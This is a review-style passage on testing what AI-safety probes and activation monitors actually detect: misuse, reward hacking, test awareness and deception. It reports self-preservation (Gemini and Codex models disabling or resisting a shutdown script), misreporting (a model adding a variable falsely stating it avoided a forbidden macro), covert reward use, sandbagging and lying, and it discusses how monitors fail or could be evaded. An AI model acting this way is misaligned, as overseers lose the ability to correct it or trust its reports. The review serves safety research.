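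Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

| Probe | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden values | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden values | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three did equally well on the real task, but the large MLP learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify individual words.

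A probe can be highly selective without detecting its target property. In the toy case, a probe with all its weight on topic would be perfect on the real labels and do badly on random ones, making it highly selective even though it doesn't detect intent. Random labels break the link with the confound as well as the link with the target, so they can expose memorization but not a confound. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

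Selectivity can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one kind of probe scored as the least selective, although the paper's other experiments had indicated the opposite. It attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a model's activations contain nothing that helps with the random task.

Control tasks are also hard to apply to monitors in practice. Belinkov notes that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to design one for whole sentences. A word can keep the same random tag each time it appears, but most requests to a chatbot appear only once.

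Researchers can instead design a control for one confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer if copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 original probes did better than their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so they had detected something besides position.

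A developer could check a misuse probe in the same way by shuffling the labels within each topic. In the toy data, all the requests on a given topic have the same label, so shuffling would change nothing and the probe trained on the shuffled labels would match the original exactly. The developer would learn that they can't use this data to distinguish intent from topic. The method works only for confounds that someone has thought of.

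### Do activations contain anything that the input doesn't?

When a probe outperforms a text monitor, it is tempting to conclude that it has found something hidden. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao sets a limit on this inference. Let O be everything that a text monitor can observe, A the activations, and Y whatever the monitor is supposed to predict. If a fixed model computes A from O, so that A = f(O), then

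I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning A would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule h for turning activations into alarms also gives a rule for turning text into alarms, h(f(O)), so the best possible text monitor is at least as good as the best possible activation monitor.

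Actual text monitors fall well short of the best possible one, so a probe can still benefit from computation that the monitored model has already done. It may need fewer training examples or less computation than a text monitor, and it may be more accurate when data is limited. Gao asks for separate evidence of each advantage. For instance, to show that a probe learns from fewer examples, a developer has to compare the two monitors at several training set sizes.

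The proposition doesn't apply if the text monitor isn't given an input that affected the activations, such as the system prompt. Gao says developers should state such omissions.

A successful probe may just have made visible information easier to use, rather than found what Gao calls "hidden intent". But the proposition doesn't rule out hidden intent, because a model's plan, if it has one, also results from its weights and its input. A text monitor can often judge a user's request from the words alone. To work out a particular model's plan, it might have to reproduce much of that model's computation, which it can't do without the weights. In practice, the equivalence between text and activations therefore matters less for questions about the model than for questions about the user.

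### Does an alarm need a theory?

Many developers would reply that a monitor has to be reliable, but that nobody needs to know why it works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team defends the general attitude in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team no longer aims to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely, and now judges methods by measurable progress on specific tasks. It accepts using a model's internals for control without understanding them, and cites probes against misuse as a useful technique. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) for tying research to objective tasks connected to concrete safety goals.

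The team had predicted that probes built from the interpretable parts that sparse autoencoders extract would work better on unfamiliar data. They mostly didn't, though the team mentions a partial exception for detecting personal information. If using interpretable parts doesn't make a probe more robust, a developer who wants a robust probe has less reason to work out what its parts mean.

Paid attackers found only one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's probe-based production system. This is evidence that the system offers protection, regardless of what the probe detects.

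An operator can't predict from a monitor's good record where it will stop detecting what it should. A household smoke alarm detects particles in the air, not fire. Anyone who knows this can predict, without testing, that burnt toast will set it off and a carbon monoxide leak won't. A developer who knows only that a probe had an AUROC of 0.99 can't make such predictions. In the toy case, a topic probe and an intent probe have the same record until they first disagree on a request.

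Critics of probes rarely make the point this generally, but several come close. Schwarz writes that a signal for security vocabulary may identify relevant material without showing what the person is asking for. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post on a personal blog, argues that a method can improve a metric without helping anyone understand the model, and that once people use metrics to decide which research continues, understanding is no longer a separate goal. This is mainly a criticism of research priorities, and a company that only wants to stop cyberattacks could accept it and keep using its probes.

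*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but fail on strategic deception. The paper recommends continually asking how a test could diverge from the real goal, and trying the method on different data.

Both sides want more tests on unfamiliar cases, but they differ over how much an operator can assume about untested ones. The critics have the better argument in principle, since a test reveals a confound only if it includes cases where either the confound or the target is present without the other, and someone has to think of those cases first. But the critics can't yet offer a theory of any production probe comparable to the physics of a smoke alarm. A developer can still learn part of what a signal means. Schwarz's pairs were enough to predict that those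 probes would flag malware analysts, even though nobody knows everything else that affects the scores.

The notes to Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda suggest that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. This is plausible if the gaps are random, but a topic probe misses every harmful request on an ordinary topic, and a second monitor trained on the same examples might miss them too.

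#### Filtering misuse

The pragmatic reply works best for misuse. People can usually label requests as harmful or harmless, so an operator can sample live traffic, estimate the probe's error rates and retrain it without settling what its signal means.

A signal that mostly tracks topic may be good enough for the first stage of a cascade. Suppose 1% of all requests are harmless questions about dangerous topics, and a probe flags 69% to 99% of them, as Schwarz's did. These false alarms add at most 1% of traffic to the second stage, which can then examine what each person is asking for. If the probe blocked requests by itself, it would turn away most of the chemists, doctors and security staff who asked such questions. An operator who believed the probe detected intent might well choose to use it that way.

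The reply is weaker when there are attackers, because an operator who discovers a gap from live traffic does so only after someone has got past the monitor. That is tolerable for spam or most petty fraud, but it may not be for help with a biological weapon, where knowing about the gap beforehand would be very valuable.

#### Claims about a model's intentions

A monitor can be judged by its reliability, without a theory of what its signal means, only if somebody can count its errors. When a monitor is supposed to detect a model's intentions, nobody can label live cases with much confidence. A developer can construct examples of deception, train a probe on them and measure its accuracy on similar examples. But to rely on that accuracy in deployment, the developer has to assume that a model with a real intention to deceive would have similar activations. That assumption is a claim about what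 the signal means, so the developer can't establish reliability first and address meaning later.

Even a perfect prediction of behaviour may not reveal the intention behind it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems and learned that it would shut down before finishing them all. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown.

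The team read Gemini's written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply with the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction. If a developer had trained a probe on the original Gemini runs and it predicted every case in which the model was about to disable the script, the name "self-preservation probe" would have fitted the labels perfectly. An operator who only wanted to protect the script could have relied on the probe whether the cause was self-preservation or confusion. But anyone who took the name literally would have expected Gemini to keep resisting after the instructions were clear.

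## How can the meaning of the signal be tested?

A name such as "self-preservation probe" is a hypothesis about what a signal means. Researchers can test it with carefully chosen inputs, by changing the activations and watching what the model does, or by converting the activations into something a person can read. Each test can rule out some explanations, but others always remain.

Goodfire's work on reward hacking is a good case to take through these tests because Goodfire makes the strong claim that models "know" when they are reward hacking. Goodfire computed a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic code examples and associates it with cheating, gaming a metric and avoiding detection.

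### Contrast sets

A contrast set varies the target while holding a suspected confound constant, or varies the confound while holding the target constant. Schwarz's pairs of requests did this for topic and intent. For reward hacking, one likely confound is whether the model is thinking about its reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model works out what will earn reward and acts accordingly. A model can do either without the other.

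| | Reward hacking | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward seeking** | Hard-codes a program to pass its tests, expecting a higher reward | Considers hard-coding, expects a grader to notice, and does the task properly |
| **No reward seeking** | Exploits a loophole with no idea of what a reward is | Does the task properly without thinking about reward |

Meinke's example for the lower-left cell is a well-known game-playing agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points. If a developer's training examples all came from the upper-left and lower-right cells, the two properties would always agree, as topic and intent did in the toy case. Examples from the other two cells would show which property the direction tracks.

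Another contrast set could keep the model's actions the same and change only its instructions. Goodfire counts copying a remembered solution as reward hacking because the model is told to solve the problem itself. A developer could score the same copied solution to the same task under an instruction that allows copying. The direction would be sensitive to breaking the rule if the score fell, but might only detect recitation if the score stayed high.

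A contrast set eliminates only the confound it controls for, so researchers also need tests that can turn up surprises.

### Texts that excite a direction

One such test is to run a large collection of ordinary text through the model and read the passages that score highest along the direction. Goodfire offers this as one way to tell a real concept from a spurious correlation. One of Goodfire's top-scoring passages describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes a machine-learning system that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but used a faint signal to hide the information it would need later.

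The direction came from code, but neither passage is code, which is good evidence against an explanation based on programming style, such as the presence of test files. But in both passages the model is reading about someone else's cheating. The direction could therefore represent the topic of gaming a metric, whether or not the model is doing it. A monitor that uses it might flag an agent that is summarizing an article about Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim for it).

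The method can also expose a confound. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained a probe to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people, then ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text. The probe gave its highest scores to punctuation, and in the training data, ChatGPT's texts more often ended with a full stop and people's with a space.

The highest-scoring passages may differ from those near the alarm threshold, so a developer should read samples from both. Reading the top passages also doesn't show what the direction misses. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that appeared to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. When they translated the text into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond at all to the French phrase for "living room". A person reading only the top English passages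 would have given the feature a reasonable name without learning that it failed in French.

### Steering and ablation

Contrast sets and top passages show when a signal appears. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to intervene. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction v to the activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

In ablation, they subtract however much of the direction the activation already contains:

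h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v

If adding Goodfire's direction made a model cheat on tasks it would otherwise solve properly, that would be evidence that the direction influences cheating. If removing the direction reduced cheating without harming ordinary coding, that would suggest the model relies on the direction to cheat.

Successful interventions don't establish what the direction means, though. In the earlier toy example, difference in means gave the direction (3, 1), where the first number stood for a dangerous topic and the second for harmful intent. Suppose the model refuses whenever the topic number exceeds 2 and ignores intent. Adding the direction to a cooking request at (0, 0) moves it to (3, 1), and the model refuses. A researcher who had named the direction "harmful intent" would conclude that intent causes refusal. Ablating the direction would seem to confirm this, because it moves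 the chemistry teacher's question from (3, 0) to (0.3, −0.9), and the model then answers it. The direction does affect refusal in both experiments, but only through its topic component, which is the confound.

Ablation has also pushed the intent number to −0.9, a value no ordinary request produces. Such changes can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the concept, so researchers compare the effect with that of a random direction of the same length. A random direction may barely affect anything the model uses, so a direction computed in the same way for an unrelated concept is a stricter comparison.

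In *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment*, researchers steered Qwen3.6-27B along the difference between "a script will verify your answer" and "a human will evaluate your answer". Steering towards the script made the model more Machiavellian and more inclined to violent actions, and steering towards the human had the opposite effect. The researchers are fairly confident of the effect but unsure how to interpret it, because the direction might represent automated grading, the absence of people, or something else that differs between the two sentences.

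If an intervention has no effect, the model may still use the concept. It may hold the same information elsewhere, or the researchers may have picked the wrong layer or token.

### Splitting activations into features

A direction such as (3, 1) is hard to name because it mixes two things. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to separate such mixtures without any labels. Besides the encoder that produces the long list of mostly zeros, each has a decoder that rebuilds the activation from it:

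h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed direction, and each z is how strongly that feature is present. Training adjusts the network to rebuild activations accurately with few z values above zero. One set of autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. Language models then write a short description of each feature, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly.

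A developer could use these features to examine what a probe depends on. If a reward-hacking probe depended mostly on a feature described as "test files", the developer would have found a likely confound. Kantamneni and colleagues found a confound this way in a dataset of headlines labelled by whether they dated from Obama's presidency. The single feature that best predicted the label responded to strings of numbers and had an AUROC of 0.78.

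The descriptions can be wrong. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 had the description "names of researchers and scientific authors". The features may also be less meaningful than they look. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) set core parts of the autoencoders to random values and left them untrained. Probes using a few of the resulting features were still accurate, and editing the features changed model behaviour about as well as with fully trained autoencoders. With tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Researchers therefore have to test a feature on new data, in the same ways as any other direction, to show that its description is correct.

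### Do interpretable features make better monitors?

If sparse-autoencoder features correspond to real concepts, probes built from them should need fewer examples and work better on unfamiliar inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks. For each task, they chose the probe that did best on validation data, first from five ordinary types and then from the same five plus the feature probes. Adding the feature probes slightly lowered the average test score. It didn't help when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered inputs, the feature probes often did worse than ordinary ones.

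Kantamneni and colleagues found that a weak comparison can mislead. Feature probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks when the feature probes could use every token and the ordinary probes could use only the last. The figure fell to 8.7% when the researchers gave the ordinary probes attention pooling, which let them use every token too.

Most results from 2026 favour ordinary probes, which are trained on raw activations, over methods that use sparse autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations generated from known features, so the labels were certain. Ordinary probes trained to find those features had an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.974, against about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) presents a training method that substantially improved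 probes on autoencoder features when they were tested on unfamiliar data, but probes on raw activations still did better. The study of GPT-4o that favoured feature probes is an exception.

A monitor with a readable rule might be worth some loss of accuracy. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) treats each feature as present or absent and combines a few of them with AND, OR, NOT and XOR. One of its rules sorts office support tickets with a single OR between two features. The table gives average accuracy on 24 tasks.

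| Classifier | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary probe | Last token, one layer | 83.8% |
| Probe on 16,384 features | Last token, one layer | 81.7% |
| GateWatch rule | All tokens, 42 layers | 80.5% |
| GateWatch rule | Last token, one layer | 74.0% |

The rules in the third row use fewer than four features on average, so a person can check all of them. They perform nearly as well as the larger probes only because they use more of the model's activations. They do worst where the answer depends on a relationship, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Reward hacking may depend on a relationship too, because whether an action counts as cheating depends on the instructions. Spanioli and David haven't tested whether people understand these rules better than a list of an ordinary probe's largest weights, or how the rules perform on live monitoring traffic.

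Even a signal with the right meaning might not improve detection. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that monitors using such a signal have no advantage over the model's own behaviour at the same false-alarm rate.

### Alarm rules built from named concepts

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, choose the concepts first and train detectors for them. They defined 23 "cognitive elements", including making a threat, taxation, building trust and creating content. An operator combines these into rules. The rule for scams in which someone impersonates a tax authority is

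threatening AND taxation

and the system raises an alarm if both elements appear anywhere in the conversation. The operator can see which words triggered each element, and can change the rule without retraining anything.

To train the detectors, Rozenfeld and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write several hundred short texts for each element. They then asked the monitored model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded its activations as it wrote. This worked better than running the model on the texts directly, but it leaves open whether a threat detector has learned to detect the model threatening someone or the model thinking about threats.

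For each of nine kinds of misuse, the tests used a contrast set of 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The set for racist content included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups. The table compares GAVEL on Mistral-7B with a classifier trained directly on activations from the nine kinds of misuse.

| | AUROC, average | False positives, average | False positives, phishing |
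|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on misuse | 0.97 | 7% | 35% |
| GAVEL rules | 0.99 | Under 1% | 0% |

GAVEL's balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless conversations that raise no alarm, was 96%. Its average detection rate was therefore about 92%.

Results were worse on ordinary conversations. GAVEL flagged 0.8% of conversations in one public collection and 8.8% in another. The higher rate would mean 88,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The number of rules may be part of the reason. If nine rules each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 8.6% of harmless conversations would trigger at least one.

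The weaknesses of a rule are also easier to find when people can read it. A crime story with a threat in the first chapter and a tax return in the last would satisfy the tax rule, since the rule doesn't specify who threatens whom or why. A school essay about an election would satisfy the rule for election propaganda, which is "creating content AND electoral politics". Yet GAVEL flagged only 2% of the related harmless conversations in that category. Either few of those conversations involved writing anything, or the detectors respond to something narrower than what they are named for.

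Rules like these depend on detectors that still work when concepts appear together. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), both linear probes and sparse autoencoders failed on new combinations of concepts that had appeared separately in training. GAVEL's detectors seem to have handled combinations better, because 54% of the harmful conversations they caught included tokens with several elements at once. When Rozenfeld and colleagues padded harmful conversations with harmless chat, GAVEL still detected more than 85% of them in every category, while a GPT-4 text monitor's detection rate fell to 12% in one category. The team didn't test attackers who try to avoid triggering the elements.

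### Turning activations into written descriptions

Sparse autoencoders and GAVEL can only report concepts on a fixed list. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list with ordinary prose. Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two modules, both made from copies of the monitored model. The verbalizer V takes one activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor R takes only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

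‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Both modules are first trained on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This initial training gives the descriptions their readable style but may also introduce biases that nobody has measured.

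#### Checks on the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against facts they already knew, such as a user's occupation implied by the context. Accuracy improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, it rose from 83% to 86%. The descriptions also agreed well with sparse-autoencoder features.

The descriptions also contained many false statements, and further training didn't reduce these. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about general themes were more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check these statements against the text, but they had no such check for statements about what the model was thinking.

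Steering is a partial substitute. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model then stopped using "rabbit" and ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half of its attempts. Replacing the activation outright had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed intervention at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a description is wrong.

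#### Unspoken awareness of being tested

In one safety test, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 declined. In one transcript, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to the situation as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description indicated awareness. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. Only two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions may have reflected that topic rather than test awareness.

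Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. They rewrote the prompts in eleven evaluations to be more realistic, and the measure fell or stayed the same in each one. This fits their interpretation, but it could also happen if the verbalizer, a copy of a capable model, inferred for itself that an activation came from an artificial scenario even though the monitored model had not.

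Steering is better evidence against that explanation. The researchers computed a direction from prompts that did or didn't say the model was being tested. Subtracting it reduced measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and adding it increased awareness, even though the scenarios stayed the same. The descriptions therefore seem to depend on something in the activations related to testing. The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, so they don't estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

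#### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

The training objective rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation, whether or not they are true. Suppose the verbalizer always swapped the words "tested" and "trusted", and the reconstructor swapped them back. The rebuilt activations, and therefore the score, would be the same, but a person reading the description would think the activation encoded being trusted when it encoded being tested.

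Paraphrasing would expose a simple code like this, because the reconstructor would take a phrase such as "relied on" in its ordinary sense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is good evidence that their systems rely mostly on ordinary meaning. This reliance isn't guaranteed, since some early runs without the practice summaries produced garbled text while reconstruction improved.

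False statements and omissions are harder to rule out. A false statement has little effect on the score if the reconstructor doesn't use it, and removing false statements harmed reconstruction less than removing true ones. An omission can also go undetected, because something important may account for very little of an activation's variance. If suspicion of being tested explained 1% of the variance, omitting it would lower the score by at most about 0.01, while the systems already fail to explain 20% to 40%.

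The method is also too slow to monitor every token, because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation. It is better suited to investigating a transcript that a monitor using less compute has flagged.

### Do models know when they are reward hacking?

Goodfire's top passages support the claim that models represent the idea of gaming a metric in a form common to code and prose. "Knowing" suggests that the model also represents its own current action as a hack and, on a stronger reading, that this recognition influences what it does.

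The timing of a signal can help separate these readings. In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 used a tool that they had rigged to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of its activations referred to deception, but only at the token where it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not planned to deceive. A reward-hacking signal that appeared only after a hack would be evidence that the model recognized the hack, but not that it had intended it.

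Other models provide some evidence for the stronger reading. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added a variable stating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the variable was a way to mislead a grader, though the model never mentioned this in its output.

In a simpler experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited a description to say that even numbers would be penalized and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when it was steered with a random direction. It had apparently been using the reward information without saying so. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't recur on Anthropic's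 public service.

These cases make it plausible that a model can recognize and act on an opportunity to cheat without writing about it. They don't show that Goodfire's direction measures that recognition, because they involve different models and a different method. To show that, researchers would have to find that activation along the same direction distinguishes permitted from forbidden copying and rises before the hack, and that adding or removing the direction changes the amount of hacking. Even then, a model could hack in a way it didn't recognize as cheating, and a monitor for recognition would not flag it.

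## Can a monitor show that a model is honest or safe?

Deception is the hardest target to test a monitor on, because to label a statement as deceptive, a developer has to know what the model believed when it made the statement and what it was trying to achieve. A reliable monitor would also be most valuable for detecting deception, because a skilful deceiver's words look honest.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. By this definition, a model isn't being deceptive when it makes a mistake or says something it knows is false without wanting anyone to believe it.

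### A probe trained on instructed lies

*Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) introduced a probe that several later studies have tested. Its training data pair simple facts with instructions telling the model either to be honest or to deceive. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, rebuilt the probe at AISI and cut the last five words off each fact before recording activations. The remaining text usually doesn't show whether the statement will be true, so the two sets of examples differ mainly in the instruction.

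*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the original probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of ability). In the insider-trading test, a model acting as a trading bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving it a chance to lie.

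Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported a detection rate of at least 96% at 1% false positives. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe's score for a reply is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the average that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from the harmless replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold on whole replies, detection on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. Since detection fell, the corrected threshold must be higher, so the original one must have flagged more than 1% of harmless replies. The mistake doesn't affect the AUROC.

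*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) measures what the activations add by comparing a text monitor alone with one combined with a probe. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* cites this work as confirming that probes trained on pairs of instructions have serious limitations, including a reliance on spurious correlations.

### Actors, reflexes and changed beliefs

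Smith and colleagues argue that tests like these may contain little or no strategic deception. A model told to deceive may just be following an instruction. In one test, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help make a bioweapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then said it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to reveal this.

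Role play causes a similar problem. One prompt in MASK, a public honesty test, casts the model as an agent guarding a secret facility where something has gone wrong. The President arrives and asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, which MASK would count as dishonest, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues compare the model to an actor, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction.

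When asked who was most likely to have written such prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications. This suggests that if a developer takes deceptive examples from contrived scenarios and honest ones from ordinary use, a probe could separate the two by detecting contrived scenarios rather than deception.

Some deceptive behaviour is a reflex. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators without any view of what they believe, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can look for the difference by changing what the other party appears to believe. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that wants to play outside and whines at the door as if it needed the toilet. If it keeps whining when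 its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. A detector that works on reflexive deception may fail on planned deception, and vice versa.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. If Gemini then calls itself Qwen, a researcher might count this as a lie. But Gemini was very hard to talk out of this identity, whereas in MASK it almost always stopped role-playing when asked. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt probably changed Gemini's belief, so its false statement was honest.

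They count a model as having a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. This works well for animals because their goals, such as food and safety, are fairly clear. A hungry dog that ignores a cupboard probably doesn't know that there is food inside. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, so several combinations can explain the same behaviour. A chatbot also does little except talk, so there may be no action to compare with its words. Agents provide better evidence because they also take actions, such as deleting a file that they might then say they kept.

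#### Labels from written reasoning

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by labeling a case as deceptive only when the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to mislead someone. These labels are fairly reliable, but deception is mislabeled as honesty when the model doesn't write down its intent. Researchers also can't tell from these labels whether a probe detects deception or just language about deception.

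In 2025 Smith and colleagues could reply that models still needed written reasoning for complicated deception, but that reply is weaker now. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of their report, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. This doesn't show that the model can plan a deception without writing anything down, but it gives developers less reason to assume that it can't.

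### Lies that models learn in training

Researchers can train a model to lie instead of prompting it to. They call a model with a deliberately trained fault a model organism. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The training might instead have changed its belief or taught it to say so by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms with public weights and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

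They then built 13 of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. For example, some treat the user as a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. When the user asks for a French translation of "I was very pleased with the trip", the model reasons that the user is female and writes "contente", the feminine form. If the user asks directly what gender the model thinks they are, it reasons that it knows the answer but should deny knowing.

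Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model's reasoning stated the belief, then tested whether the belief affected unfamiliar tasks. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of cases with the older Qwen version and 78% with the newer one. These results are better evidence of belief than a false statement alone, because a memorized denial would not change the grammar of a translation.

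Besides the Goldowsky-Dill probe, they tested two detectors that use follow-up questions. Their own Did-You-Lie probe scores the activation where the model answers yes or no to "did you lie?" The other classifies the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The table gives median results, with thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to lies and honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

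| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the detection rate is only 4 percentage points above the false-positive rate. The same probe's AUROC of 0.75 shows its scores still contain some information about trained lies, but classifying responses at this threshold uses little of it.

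The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, without fine-tuning it to do so, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still did no better than chance, so it apparently doesn't transfer to this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its decline.

A language model that read the whole transcript, including the reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had chosen model organisms whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Any similar test has some version of this problem, because to show that a model is lying, researchers need another way to establish what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Such tests can therefore include only lies that some existing method can expose, and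 they may overstate how well detectors would do on other lies.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all the detectors tended to be better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. No one has shown that this also holds for trained lies.

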